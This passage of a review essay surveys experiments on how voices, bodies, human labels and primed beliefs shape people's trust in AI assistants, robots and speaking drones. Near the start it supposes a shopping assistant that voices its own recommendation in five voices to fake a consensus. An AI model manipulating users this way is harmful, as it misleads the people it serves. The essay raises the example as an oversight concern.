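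Lee and Nass argue that people were responding to imagined speakers, because the sense of social presence statistically accounted for the gain in persuasion. Part of that link may come from the questionnaire, which asked how easily listeners could tell the reviewers apart. Hearing five different voices would raise that rating even for someone who imagined nobody.

The listeners who heard five voices were also right to think of several people, since real Amazon customers wrote the reviews, a fact that the single voice hid. Using several voices becomes misleading when one model writes all the opinions. For example, a shopping assistant could deliver its own recommendation in five voices and sound like a consensus. Lee and Nass did not test that case, but *AI, Take the Wheel* gives a reason to worry about it, because teams gave up correct answers far more often when two AI systems agreed on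 a wrong one.

Nass and his colleagues found in *Computers are Social Actors* that participants treated two voices as two social actors and one voice as a single actor, whether the speech came from one computer or two. If this holds for newer devices, people could still see Robin as the same actor after it moves from a phone to a robot, as long as it keeps its voice. But the experiment used desktop computers, which look much alike and don't move, so participants had little reason to tell actors apart by their hardware.

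### Does a body matter once the system can speak?

In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) gave the hardware a better chance to make a difference. They made three-minute videos in which a woman plans a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was a smart speaker in half the videos and a humanoid robot with lights in its eyes and mouth in the other half. It had one of four voices: an old-fashioned text-to-speech voice, a newer AI-generated one, a recording of a man, or the same recording altered to sound robotic. Each of the 785 participants watched one video and answered questions from the woman's point of view.

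Thirty-two viewers complained that the altered recording was unclear, weird or unpleasant, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis. Among the other voices, neither the voice nor the body made a significant difference to trust in Otto, whether as one might trust a person (for competence, benevolence and integrity) or as one might trust a piece of technology (for functionality, helpfulness and reliability).

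Otto's voice had a clear effect on how human-like it seemed, and its body had a small one. The gap between the old-fashioned voice and the human recording was about four times as large as the gap between the two bodies. Unexpectedly, viewers rated the plain speaker slightly more human-like than the humanoid robot. A robot built to look human may draw attention to the ways it doesn't, while a speaker leaves the listener free to imagine. Haresamudram and colleagues mention a study of banking chatbots that fits this explanation: people found a clever system with no body more human-like than one with a badly designed appearance. They also mention an experiment with the opposite result, in which robots with voices seemed more human-like than voices alone, so the particular robot probably matters.

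The lack of any effect on trust may be due to Otto booking the holiday successfully in every video. Trust was high in every group, and viewers who have just watched an assistant succeed have little reason to judge its reliability by its voice or face. Romeo, Torre and colleagues similarly argue in *Putting Robots in Context* that trust in robots depends heavily on context, so a feature that affects trust in one situation may have no effect in another.

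In an experiment by Krantz and colleagues (2022), described by Haresamudram and colleagues, people lost trust in a silent robot after it failed. When the robot could speak, trust stayed about as high as if it had behaved perfectly. This is worrying for oversight, because a failure is evidence that should lower trust.

Becker, Braach and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Robots' Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance*, also studied a robot that made mistakes. After 60 people helped them choose one natural and one mechanical voice, another 68 played the guessing game Battleship with a robot assistant that repeatedly gave bad advice. The researchers recorded how often players took the advice and how quickly they responded. Players were still more likely to rely on the robot when it had the natural voice, and they also perceived it as safer. The voice had no direct effect on trust.

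Becker and colleagues conclude that natural voices might not lead to over-reliance, but their finding makes this hard to accept without more detail. If the voice made players follow wrong advice more often, they were over-relying on the robot, whatever they thought of it. Their choices may have been reasonable, though, if they only kept listening to a robot that had been wrong before and was sometimes right. The natural voice was also easier to understand, which may have made its advice easier to carry out. Still, the experiment is a good example of reliance rising without a matching rise in trust.

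### A place in the room

An AI can also seem physically present without a body. Cheng, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, made an AI seem to walk around a room by changing only what people heard. They had 24 participants sit on a swivel chair and chat with one of Google's Gemini models about subjects such as a recent holiday. Participants wore headphones that leave the ears open, and cameras tracked their heads so that the voice stayed at a fixed point in the room when they turned. Each person had four three-minute conversations, two with a voice that moved around the room and two with a voice that had no location. One conversation of each kind also included footsteps, rustling clothes and the sounds of someone typing, pouring water or stapling paper.

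Both techniques made people feel more strongly that they and the AI were in the same place. Thirteen participants said in interviews that the moving voice gave the AI more presence, and four described turning to look at it. But with the footsteps and other noises, people felt that they and the AI paid less attention to each other, liked the AI less and ranked the conversation lower. Their conversations, which averaged about 400 words, were also about 20 words shorter. Cheng and colleagues report that the noises reduced understanding as well, but in their results section they describe the ratings for understanding as higher with the noises, so that finding is uncertain.

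The participants' irritation may have been a normal social response. The researchers had modelled the AI on a colleague who potters about while chatting, and a colleague who staples papers while someone describes their holiday can seem rude. If so, the noises made people believe in the AI's body enough to mind what it was doing.

Trustworthiness was one of five items in the scale for liking, and the researchers report only the combined score, so the experiment can't show whether presence affected trust. It does show that people can feel closer to an AI while liking it less. Designers can't assume that giving an AI a body will make people trust it more.

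### When a person speaks a chatbot's words

In *A Truly Human Interface* (2015), Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie gave a chatbot the most human body available, a real person, who sat face to face with a participant and repeated the chatbot's replies aloud in real time. They called this combination an "echoborg" and compared it with the same kind of chatbot on a text screen.

The first study was a Turing test, in which participants try to tell whether they are dealing with a machine. Having a person speak the chatbot's words (an "echoborg") did not improve the chatbot's chance of passing, although participants rated it as more human-like. In the second study, participants had to decide whether the words came from a chatbot or from someone pretending to be one. Those who met the echoborg were more likely to think someone was pretending. In the third study, participants were not told that a chatbot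 was involved. The great majority of those who met the echoborg did not sense anything robotic, unlike those who read the words on a screen.

The human body therefore had the most effect when people had no reason to ask where the words came from. Participants in the Turing test were looking for a machine and judged the conversation with that in mind. In the third study, participants saw a person talking and assumed the words were that person's own, as almost anyone would. Most people who encounter a talking machine in public are closer to the participants in the third study, because they are out shopping or catching a train and nobody has asked them to identify the speaker.

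In a 2016 follow-up, Corti and Gillespie counted how often people tried to repair misunderstandings, for example by asking what the other party had meant. People did this more when a person spoke the chatbot's words aloud than when they read the words on a screen, and more when they did not know that a program was choosing the words. This suggests that a human-like interface does not simply make people passive. But repairing a misunderstanding is a fairly mild form of correction, because someone who asks "What do you mean?" is trying to understand the speaker and may still believe everything the speaker says.

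### Whose voice comes from a drone?

Source attribution is a listener's judgement of who or what is speaking through a device. People disagree about this even when the device is a phone. For *Voices in and of the Machine* (2019), Andrea Guzman interviewed people who used the voice assistants on their phones. Some thought of the voice as the phone itself, while others thought of the assistant as something separate inside the phone.

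When a voice comes from a drone, there are more possibilities for who is speaking. Suppose a drone stops above a crowded beach and tells everyone to leave the water because of a dangerous current. A swimmer might think that the machine has detected the current and is speaking for itself. She might think that a pilot is speaking into a microphone on the promenade, or take the words as an official order from the lifeguard service. If the voice is Robin's, and she talks to Robin every day, she might think that Robin is speaking to her. More than one of these can be true, since a lifeguard service could run Robin on a drone with a pilot standing by.

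Her guess affects what she does next. If she imagines a pilot, she may wave or shout and expect an answer. She may also assume that somebody has already seen the child drifting out to sea, and so not raise the alarm. If she thinks of the lifeguards, she knows whom to obey and where to complain. If she thinks of Robin, she may carry over all the trust she built up while asking about recipes and train tickets, although those conversations are no evidence that Robin can judge a current.

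Listeners may also be unsure who is speaking. If a voice says "This is the police", how far they can rely on the claim depends on how well they can check it. A police officer at the door can show identification and answer questions. A drone may be too far away for its markings to be read, and anyone with a drone and a loudspeaker can play a recording. People who believe a false claim may let a stranger direct their movements, while those who have learned to doubt such claims may ignore a real warning. A convincing human voice doesn't solve the problem, since an impostor can use one too.

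Several things could influence the listener's guess, and researchers have studied them unevenly.

The evidence is strongest for voice, but most of it comes from devices other than drones. Experiments by Nass and his colleagues show that people count speakers by counting voices. Moore and colleagues led most of their participants to perceive a second agent in a robot's gripper, partly by using a slightly higher voice. These findings suggest that a familiar synthetic voice would make listeners think of the persona, while a voice with coughs, hesitations and wind in the microphone would make them think of a human pilot. No drone experiment described here directly supports either prediction.

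Movement affects how people see drones. In *Drone & Me* (2015), Jessica Cauchard and colleagues let people direct a drone however came naturally, while a hidden operator flew it. Participants treated it like a person or a pet, for instance by beckoning it closer. The following year, Cauchard and other colleagues showed that people could recognise emotional states built into a drone's flight path. These drones seemed like someone without talking, but the studies concern only the drone's character, and a listener could find a drone timid and still think a pilot was speaking through it. If a drone turned towards a person just as it said her name, the voice would probably seem like its own, but this is a guess from everyday experience with people.

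A flying drone always makes rotor noise, which can drown out the words but can also show listeners that the source is a machine. In 2017 Andrew Christian and Randolph Cabell of NASA found signs that the noise of small drones annoys people more than that of road vehicles at the same sound level. Cheng and colleagues note that a robot's incidental noises can influence how competent, trustworthy and human-like people think it is. Their participants felt an AI's presence more strongly when it made noises, but liked it less. Rotor noise might have both effects too, though rotors don't suggest a human body as footsteps do. None of these researchers asked listeners whose voice they had heard through the noise.

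Distance changes several of these cues. As a drone moves away, its voice and rotors both get quieter, so the words are no easier to pick out from the rotor noise, and both become harder to hear over traffic or surf. A distant listener also can't see the markings, the camera or any face on a screen, and has to rely on what the voice says about itself. None of the studies described here tested whether distance changes source attribution.

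Markings such as a crest, a colour scheme or flashing blue lights are the most direct way to name an institution. People presumably read them on a drone as they do on a van, though this too is an inference. Forging markings is also easier than keeping a voice consistent over months of conversation.

*Migratable AI* provides some indirect evidence about the effect of prior acquaintance. People trusted a set of devices most when the look, the voice and the shared information all carried over between devices. Someone who hears Robin's voice from a drone that has no information about her may suspect an imitation, while an unfamiliar voice that mentions her travel plans may alarm her. The participants met their agents indoors and at close range, and knew that they were in a study, so the result may not apply to a voice from a drone overhead.

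### What drone experiments have measured

*Gendered Voices Effect in Social Drones* (2023) describes an experiment at a South Korean university with a drone that acted as a campus tour guide. Sixty students, half of them women, heard it speak in either a male or a female voice. The drone's voice did not affect how credible they found it or their sense of presence. Women had a more positive attitude towards the male-voiced drone and felt more presence than men did.

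With about thirty people for each voice, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference in credibility, roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, and could easily have missed a modest one. Both groups heard a human-like voice from a drone, so the comparison can't show whether a drone with a voice is more credible than a silent one or than the same guide on a phone. Students who found the guide credible might also have been thinking of the drone, the university or whoever wrote the tour.

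A newer prototype adds a face and a language model. In *HoverAI*, Jin, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) built a 1.2-kilogram drone with a camera, a small laser projector and a thin plastic screen. The projector shows a talking face with lip movements that match the words. The drone's software estimates the age and sex of the person in front of it, then picks one of four faces (a younger or older woman or man) and a matching voice. A language model sorts what the person says into flight commands, such as "follow" and "land", and questions, which the system answers from a store of about 150 facts on robotics and museum objects.

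Jin and colleagues had twelve people each spend five minutes with the drone in a laboratory, and measured how well it processed what it heard and saw. It got about 18 in every 100 words wrong, told commands from questions in about 90% of cases, and correctly judged whether people were over or under thirty in 91.7%. It responded in just under a second. The researchers did not measure trust, and they say they did not assess whether the face reduces uncertainty about the drone or increases its social presence.

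The prototype also differs from a drone that speaks aloud because participants heard its voice through headphones and spoke into a microphone next to the mouth, while a computer on the ground processed the sound. A bystander without headphones would see a moving mouth but hear only the rotors. This setup makes sense because rotors are loud, but it removes the rotor noise and distance that would complicate source attribution outdoors.

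The system's main confusion over commands was between the order "stay" and a conversational "wait", which matters for oversight because a person might naturally say "wait" to stop something. A more human-like face could encourage people to speak to a drone as loosely as they speak to each other, when safety requires the exact word the software recognises. Nobody has yet shown that this drone's face changes how people phrase commands, and Jin and colleagues don't report any accident of this kind, but they do warn that a lifelike face may lead people to credit the drone with intentions it doesn't have.

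Changing the face to suit the user also complicates the idea of one persona. Two friends visiting a museum together could each meet a different guide from the same drone, and a mistake about someone's age could change the guide again. If they later compared notes about bad directions, they might blame two guides. It makes sense to complain about one human guide and praise another because people differ, but both of the drone's faces would use the same software and the same 150 facts.

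Jin and colleagues also cite research in which uncertainty about a drone's intentions reduced people's trust in it in public places. That gives designers a good reason to have drones announce what they are about to do. But a drone can say "I am going to land here" without a human face or a name, and a plain announcement might remove most of the uncertainty. Jin and colleagues recommend comparing the talking face with drones that have a fixed face or none, which would show how much the persona adds.

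### The same AI on a phone and on a drone

None of these experiments compares the same AI on a screen and on a drone, so the effect of the drone itself is unknown. To isolate it, researchers would have to change only the device and keep the model, voice and prepared answers the same. For example, visitors to a large museum could get directions from a phone, a loudspeaker on a pole, a drone parked on a stand or a drone in flight. Comparing the pole with the parked drone would show the effect of the drone's appearance, and comparing the parked drone with the flying one would show the effect of flight and noise. The researchers would need to confirm that every group could make out the words, or they might mistake a failure to hear for distrust.

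Some of the directions should be wrong, and correct maps should be posted on the walls. The researchers could then record who looks at a map, who follows a wrong direction and, in the drone group, who tells the drone to stop when it heads the wrong way. Half the participants should have used the persona on their own phones for a few weeks beforehand, so that the researchers can separate the effect of familiarity with the persona from the effect of the device.

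Afterwards, researchers should first ask participants an open question, such as "Who was speaking to you?", because a trust questionnaire that begins by mentioning "the assistant" would suggest an answer. They should also ask participants whom they would complain to. Participants who name the persona may differ in other ways from those who name a pilot or the museum, so in a second experiment researchers would have to tell randomly chosen groups different things about the source while the drone behaved identically.

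The study would need many more participants than the existing drone studies. Suppose 40% of phone users and 50% of drone users would follow a wrong direction. If each visitor gets one wrong direction, the researchers need about 385 people per device, or 1,540 for four devices, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. HoverAI's battery lasts about twelve minutes, so testing the drone group alone would take weeks. Videos would be quicker and cheaper, but people watching at home can't get lost in the museum or order the drone to land.

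## What does the belief itself do, when the system stays the same?

If a company gives Robin a warmer manner and users then trust it more, they may be responding to the new replies, which could be clearer or more flattering than before, or to a new belief about who is writing them. The redesign can't show which, because it changes both. Researchers can isolate the effect of the belief by keeping the system the same and changing only what they tell people about it beforehand. Sundar and Nass's study of computers and programmers used this method, as did Jucks's study of chatbot descriptions.

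The method has its own weakness, because participants can guess from the description what answer the researchers expect. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is caring may rate its empathy highly to be polite. Ratings are easier to sway this way than choices.

### One chatbot, three descriptions

Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu, Ed Finn and Pattie Maes used the method on a chatbot for mental health support, in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023). They randomly split 310 people into three groups and told one that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about users' wellbeing, and the third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Participants then talked to the chatbot for about 30 minutes to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. About half of each group talked to a version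 that ran on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA.

According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people told that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. Liu thinks the warning made people suspicious in general and left them to form their own opinion. They may also have doubted that a university would give them a manipulative chatbot.

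The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, grouped by the description people received. An asterisk marks rows where the three groups differ significantly.

| Rating | No motives | Manipulative | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy* | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3: empathetic* | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| GPT-3: effective in giving mental health advice* | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| GPT-3: would recommend to a friend* | 3.89 | 3.83 | 4.83 |
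| GPT-3: generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.96 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |

With GPT-3, people who expected a caring chatbot gave it the highest ratings on every measure, although the difference in general helpfulness could be chance. People who received the warning trusted the chatbot less than the neutral group did, but they thought its advice was about as effective and were about as willing to recommend it. This suggests that a warning may not make users careful.

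The descriptions made no significant difference to trust in ELIZA. Participants in every group strongly agreed that it repeated itself and talked nonsense, and half an hour of using it seems to have outweighed what the researchers had told them. A description probably matters most when a system is good enough that users can't easily see its faults.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also asked people after the chat what they thought the chatbot's motives were. Trust in GPT-3 differs much more when its users are grouped by their answers: 5.17 among those who thought it caring and 2.38 among those who thought it manipulative. The conversation itself may have contributed to this larger gap, since someone who found it unhelpful might conclude that the chatbot was manipulative. ELIZA's results suggest that this happens. Its users trusted it equally little whatever the researchers had told them, yet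 those who decided that it cared rated its trustworthiness at 3.13, compared with 1.35 among those who decided that it was manipulative.

### How a belief can change the replies

The system in this experiment stayed the same only at the start. A language model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, so what a user types affects the replies. Two people might ask Robin for help with sleeping badly. One expects kindness, and explains that she lies awake worrying about her exams and would love some ideas. The other expects a trick, and asks what Robin is trying to get out of him. The model can address her specific problem and continue in her friendly tone, but he will probably get a stiff, general answer because it is responding to an accusation.

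Both then treat Robin's reply as evidence. She finds Robin kind and confides more, while he finds Robin evasive and presses harder. Neither can see what Robin would have written to the other, so each may honestly report that experience confirmed what they expected. In this feedback loop, the belief shapes the user's words, the words shape the replies, and the replies support the belief. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that the loop runs in both directions, with warm users making the AI warmer and hostile users making it more negative.

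The evidence is stronger for conversations becoming more negative than for their becoming more positive. The researchers scored how positive each message was with two standard text-analysis programs. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot manipulative, both the users' messages and the chatbot's became more negative as the conversation went on, according to both programs. Among those who thought it caring, the chatbot's messages became significantly more positive according to one program, and the rise was just short of significant according to the other. These users' own messages showed no significant trend on either.

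The trends are also slight. Even in the steepest, a message's position in the conversation explains only about 3% of the variation in how positive it was. The published trend lines also group people by the motive they attributed to the AI after the chat, so the belief may again have come from the conversation. If a conversation soured for some other reason, such as a clumsy reply about a bereavement, it would produce the same downward line and the same judgment that the AI was manipulative. Grouping people by the description they were randomly given would be a cleaner test.

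ELIZA's conversations showed no such trends among people who thought it caring or manipulative. This fits the explanation, because ELIZA's templates can't detect a user's mood. The experiment therefore gives some support for the loop, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues observed it only briefly and call for research on its long-term effects. Months of conversation could strengthen or weaken a user's first impression of Robin.

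### Human or AI on the label

One way to remove the loop is to write every reply in advance. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) did this in an experiment on friendship, reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness*. The paper's full title adds a condition, that the AI does better only when it carries a human label. Heidelberg University left this condition out of the headline of its announcement, *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human*.

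In two linked studies, 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes taking turns with an unseen partner to answer questions about themselves, a procedure that makes strangers feel close. Six real students had written some of the partners' answers beforehand in a laboratory, and Google's PaLM 2 had written the others in the character of six invented students. Random pauses made the exchange seem live.

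In the study of labels, 334 of these people answered personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was. The researchers told some that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of the truth. Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant feeling closer. The average rating was 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label.

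The label therefore changed people's feelings even though the replies did not depend on what they wrote. People who thought they were writing to an AI also wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198. In a live chat, shorter messages would give a model less to respond to, which might widen the gap. People who saw the AI label still felt about one point closer to their partner by the end than after the opening introductions, so the label did not prevent a bond.

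The headline finding that AI outdid humans comes from the groups who saw the human label. People in these groups felt closer after reading the AI's answers (4.48) than after reading the students' (3.85), probably because the AI's answers revealed more about its invented characters. With the AI label, the reported averages imply roughly 3.7 for both kinds of answer, so the advantage seems to vanish. But Kleinert and colleagues found no significant effect of the label on the size of the AI's advantage, so the claim that AI outdoes humans "only when labelled as human" is stronger than their test supports.

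Some participants with the AI label may have felt less close because the AI gave an age, home town and degree subject, which were obviously false. They might have felt closer to an AI that spoke as an AI. The experiment also can't show how the label affected trust. The researchers had planned to measure trust with a game for real money, but 47.4% of participants handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse.

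Other studies also found that people respond less favorably to a partner labeled as AI, and that the replies themselves matter. In an earlier experiment that Kleinert and colleagues cite, people compared replies to someone's emotional situation. They preferred the AI's replies until they learned where the replies came from, and then they preferred the human ones. In four studies by Joshua Wenger's team, described in *The AI empathy paradox*, people chose a human over ChatGPT to respond to them with empathy 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic. Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, found that reactions to AI-written answers depended on how good and how human-like the answers seemed.

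### Intelligence and feelings

The label "human" implies many things, including knowledge, a past and the ability to be hurt, and these may not all affect trust in the same way. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, separated some of them by asking 410 American adults about ChatGPT's mental capacities. Participants rated from 1 to 100 how far they thought it had conscious experiences. They also rated it on ten abilities that make up intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten that make up experience, such as guilt and hope.

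In another part of the study, participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so it was right about 62% of the time, the same as people answering on their own. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched to it 58% of the time. This barely changed their final accuracy, because the advice was no better than their own guesses.

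People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often on a quiz about populations, while those who attributed more experience to it, such as feelings of guilt or hope, took its advice slightly less often. For consciousness, the correlation with taking advice was −0.10, too weak to establish a negative link, but the data were about fifty times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people see knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, and may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased. That would be a natural reaction here, since emotions don't help answer questions about populations.

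People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they were no more likely to follow its answers. A survey of stated trust alone would not have shown this difference.

These are correlations, so they can't show that a belief caused anyone to accept or refuse advice. Heavy users of social AI apps such as Replika, for example, attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and also took less advice. Something about those users, such as what they want from an AI, might explain both. Taking advice could also lead people to think the adviser clever, although the order of the two tasks was random and made no clear difference to the ratings. A missing correlation doesn't rule out an effect either. If belief in consciousness made people follow advice but the believers were also more stubborn by temperament, the two effects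 could cancel out. The result does count against the expectation that people who see more of a mind in an AI will follow its advice most.

### Does believing in the persona mean trusting it more?

To show what a belief causes, researchers have to induce it in people chosen at random. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, using three videos of under five minutes. The first presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, the second presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as possible companions with intentions. All three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. A fourth group watched no video.

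In the first study, with 470 people, those who watched the companion video rated the AI's mental capacities higher. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated its cognitive abilities 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and its emotional abilities 2.15, compared with 1.62. But they trusted its outputs significantly less than people who had watched the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77 out of 7), which suggests that seeing more of a mind in an AI isn't enough to produce trust.

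Nine months later, 604 new participants watched the same videos or none, then answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. The companion video again led people to attribute more of a mind to language models. But the people who watched it agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% to 75.8% in the other groups, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The estimate for the companion group could be off by about five points either way, so the study could have missed a small effect.

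The machine video did change behaviour in one respect. Its viewers agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all the groups, but were as willing as others to accept the consistent ones. The video may have helped them notice when an answer contradicted itself. That didn't necessarily make them more accurate, because a self-contradictory answer was as likely to be right as wrong.

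A description may also fail to change the belief. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 participants news stories that described language models in either human or computational terms. The wording made no difference to how much of a mind they attributed to the models. A few phrases in a news story may have less effect than a video made to change the belief. Experience with the system can also undo a belief. People who watched the companion video rated Theta's kind of AI lower on cognitive abilities if they had already worked through its answers.

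So concluding that she trusts Robin more because she believes in Robin takes two further assumptions. The first is that she thinks well of Robin. A user who is convinced that Robin works for the railway and wants to save the railway the cost of a refund believes in the persona completely, but she has good reason to doubt the deadline Robin gives her. The people who decided that the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative also saw it as a mind with motives, and they trusted it least.

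The quality she attributes to Robin must also be relevant to the task. Believing that Robin has read every railway's rules gives her a reason to expect it to know a refund deadline, but believing that it can feel hurt does not. Caring is part of a counsellor's work, which may be why the caring description raised trust in a mental health chatbot while the companion video did not change answers to factual questions. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because one collected ratings and the other recorded choices. Colombatto and colleagues expect that attributed emotion could matter more than attributed intelligence when the advice concerns relationships or mental health. If they are right, the people most likely to follow Robin's advice about leaving a partner would be those who think Robin feels for them, and researchers could not identify them by asking factual questions such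 as the populations of countries.

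## Do people trust a more human-like AI more?

A company has little control over what users believe about its assistant, but it can easily give the assistant a name, a face or a friendlier way of writing. Early experiments suggested that these features would make people trust the assistant more.

In 2014 Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put people in a driving simulator. Some drove a normal car, some sat in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and the rest sat in the same self-driving car with a woman's voice and the name Iris. People trusted the self-driving car more when it had the voice and name, and blamed it less for a crash that another driver caused. In 2016 Ewart de Visser and colleagues gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. People's trust fell less when the advice seemed to come from an animated character or a human than when it came from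 a plain computer.

These experiments compared human-like machines with machines that had few human features. A modern chatbot already writes fluently and says "I", so giving it a name and a warmer tone is a smaller change. Recent experiments have tested whether this change still affects trust.

### Making a chatbot seem more human

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in ten countries what made a chatbot seem human. Each participant had first chatted for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as cooking. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and wrote in the participant's own language. When participants answered in their own words, 32.1% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24.4% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22.5% how fast it replied. Fewer than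 0.5% mentioned consciousness, but 75% rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious when a questionnaire asked about it directly, so some of them may not have thought about it until then. The percentages for the comments are rough, because a language model sorted the comments into categories and human coders often disagreed about which categories applied.

The researchers used these answers to design an experiment with another 2,400 people in six countries. They varied the chatbot's style and its sociability. The human-like style included a name such as Alex, a picture of a person, emojis, informal language and pauses of varying length. The sociable version was warm and empathetic, and asked friendly follow-up questions. Participants got both features, one or neither, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

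The two features together raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and each alone raised them by about 0.2. The features did not significantly change how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was.

The human-like features didn't make people trust the chatbot more on average either. Participants played a game in which they could keep 100 points, worth 2.5 cents each, or send some to the AI. The experimenters tripled any points sent, and the AI then decided how many to return. People sent almost exactly as many points to the most human-like chatbot as to the least human-like one. With about 600 people in each group, the result rules out an average difference of more than about 0.12 standard deviations in either direction, which is small. Trust ratings showed no significant overall increase. People wrote more to the most human-like version, apparently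 because it wrote more to them.

The game measures one kind of trust, though, which is whether players expect the AI to share its winnings. Players had read in the instructions that it aimed to maximise its own points, and that warning may have affected their trust more than the AI's name or warmth did. Someone deciding whether to believe Robin about a refund deadline has to judge whether Robin has the rules right, and the game hardly tests that.

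For *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) ran an experiment in which 1,256 people, mostly Americans, asked a simulated adviser how to invest their savings. The researchers varied the adviser's name ("David" or a bot number), picture (a person or a computer) and writing style. The friendlier style raised ratings of how human the adviser seemed by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. A photograph of a person raised them by 0.20, a borderline result, and the name made almost no difference.

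None of these features significantly changed cognitive trust, which is confidence in the adviser's ability, or affective trust, which is confidence in its care and goodwill. But participants who saw the adviser as more human-like trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

Reani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that seeming human leads to trust, but they couldn't randomly assign how human the adviser seemed to each participant. As in Cohn and colleagues' experiment with spoken answers, people who enjoyed the conversation may just have rated everything highly.

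The financial experiment found no effect of design on trust, but this too is weak evidence, and a modest effect remains possible. The fully human-like adviser scored 0.57 points higher on human-likeness than the fully machine-like one. In the researchers' analysis, each extra point of human-likeness was associated with about 0.22 points more cognitive trust. Even if that link were entirely causal, the human-like design would raise cognitive trust by only about 0.12 points (0.57 × 0.22), and an experiment with about 157 people per version would usually miss a difference that small.

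### Competence, warmth and personality

"Human-like" covers several qualities, and they don't all affect trust in the same way. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied some of them separately with 115 people in Los Angeles (average age about 21). Half the participants used nine versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth and competence. The other half used nine versions that differed in cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling, or in a chatbot's case appearing to).

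The table shows how much average ratings on a 1-to-7 scale changed when the researchers raised each quality from its lowest level to its highest.

| Quality raised | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Not significant | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | Not significant |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust but didn't make the chatbot seem significantly more human. Affective empathy made it seem significantly more human but didn't significantly increase trust. A company could therefore increase users' trust in Robin by improving its answers, whereas having it share their frustration could make it seem more human without increasing trust.

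Participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by 2.97 points from its lowest level to its highest, and their ratings of its warmth rose by 2.83 points, so competence's larger effect on trust wasn't just due to the researchers varying it more. Cognitive empathy may also have affected trust partly by making the chatbot seem more competent, since participants rated the versions with more cognitive empathy about 0.8 points higher on competence.

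Most of the gain in trust came from moving from minimal to medium competence, which raised trust by 1.97 points. Moving from medium to maximal competence added only 0.34. It is sensible to distrust a chatbot that gives poor answers, so much of this effect is good calibration. The smaller second gain suggests that making a reasonably competent chatbot seem more competent may add less trust.

Each participant rated nine versions of the chatbot, which may have exaggerated the differences. A cold reply probably seems colder just after a warm one, and after a few conversations people can guess what the researchers are changing. The same problem may explain the very large effects in *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*. There, 80 people each rated AI medical assistants with three levels of human-like appearance, with and without empathic replies. Both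 features raised trust, and by one standard measure appearance accounted for 90% of the relevant variation in the ratings. In Reani and colleagues' financial experiment, each participant saw only one adviser, and a photograph of a person made no significant difference to trust. Ordinary users are more like those participants, since they seldom compare six versions of an assistant in one sitting.

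In an exploratory analysis of an experiment with robots, *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* found that people who thought a robot was warmer expected to trust it more. How human-like they thought it was did not significantly predict how much they expected to trust it.

A chatbot can also have too much personality. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) had 150 Americans spend up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with one of three versions of a GPT-4o chatbot, which had all of the "big five" personality traits set to low, medium or high. According to Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, the versions differed in how they answered a question about cultural activities in Manhattan. The low version listed options such as a Broadway show, the medium one added some context and a restrained offer to say more, and the high one enthusiastically described a "cultural playground".

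The table gives average ratings for trust, out of 7, and for human-likeness, out of 5.

| Personality | Trust | Human-likeness |
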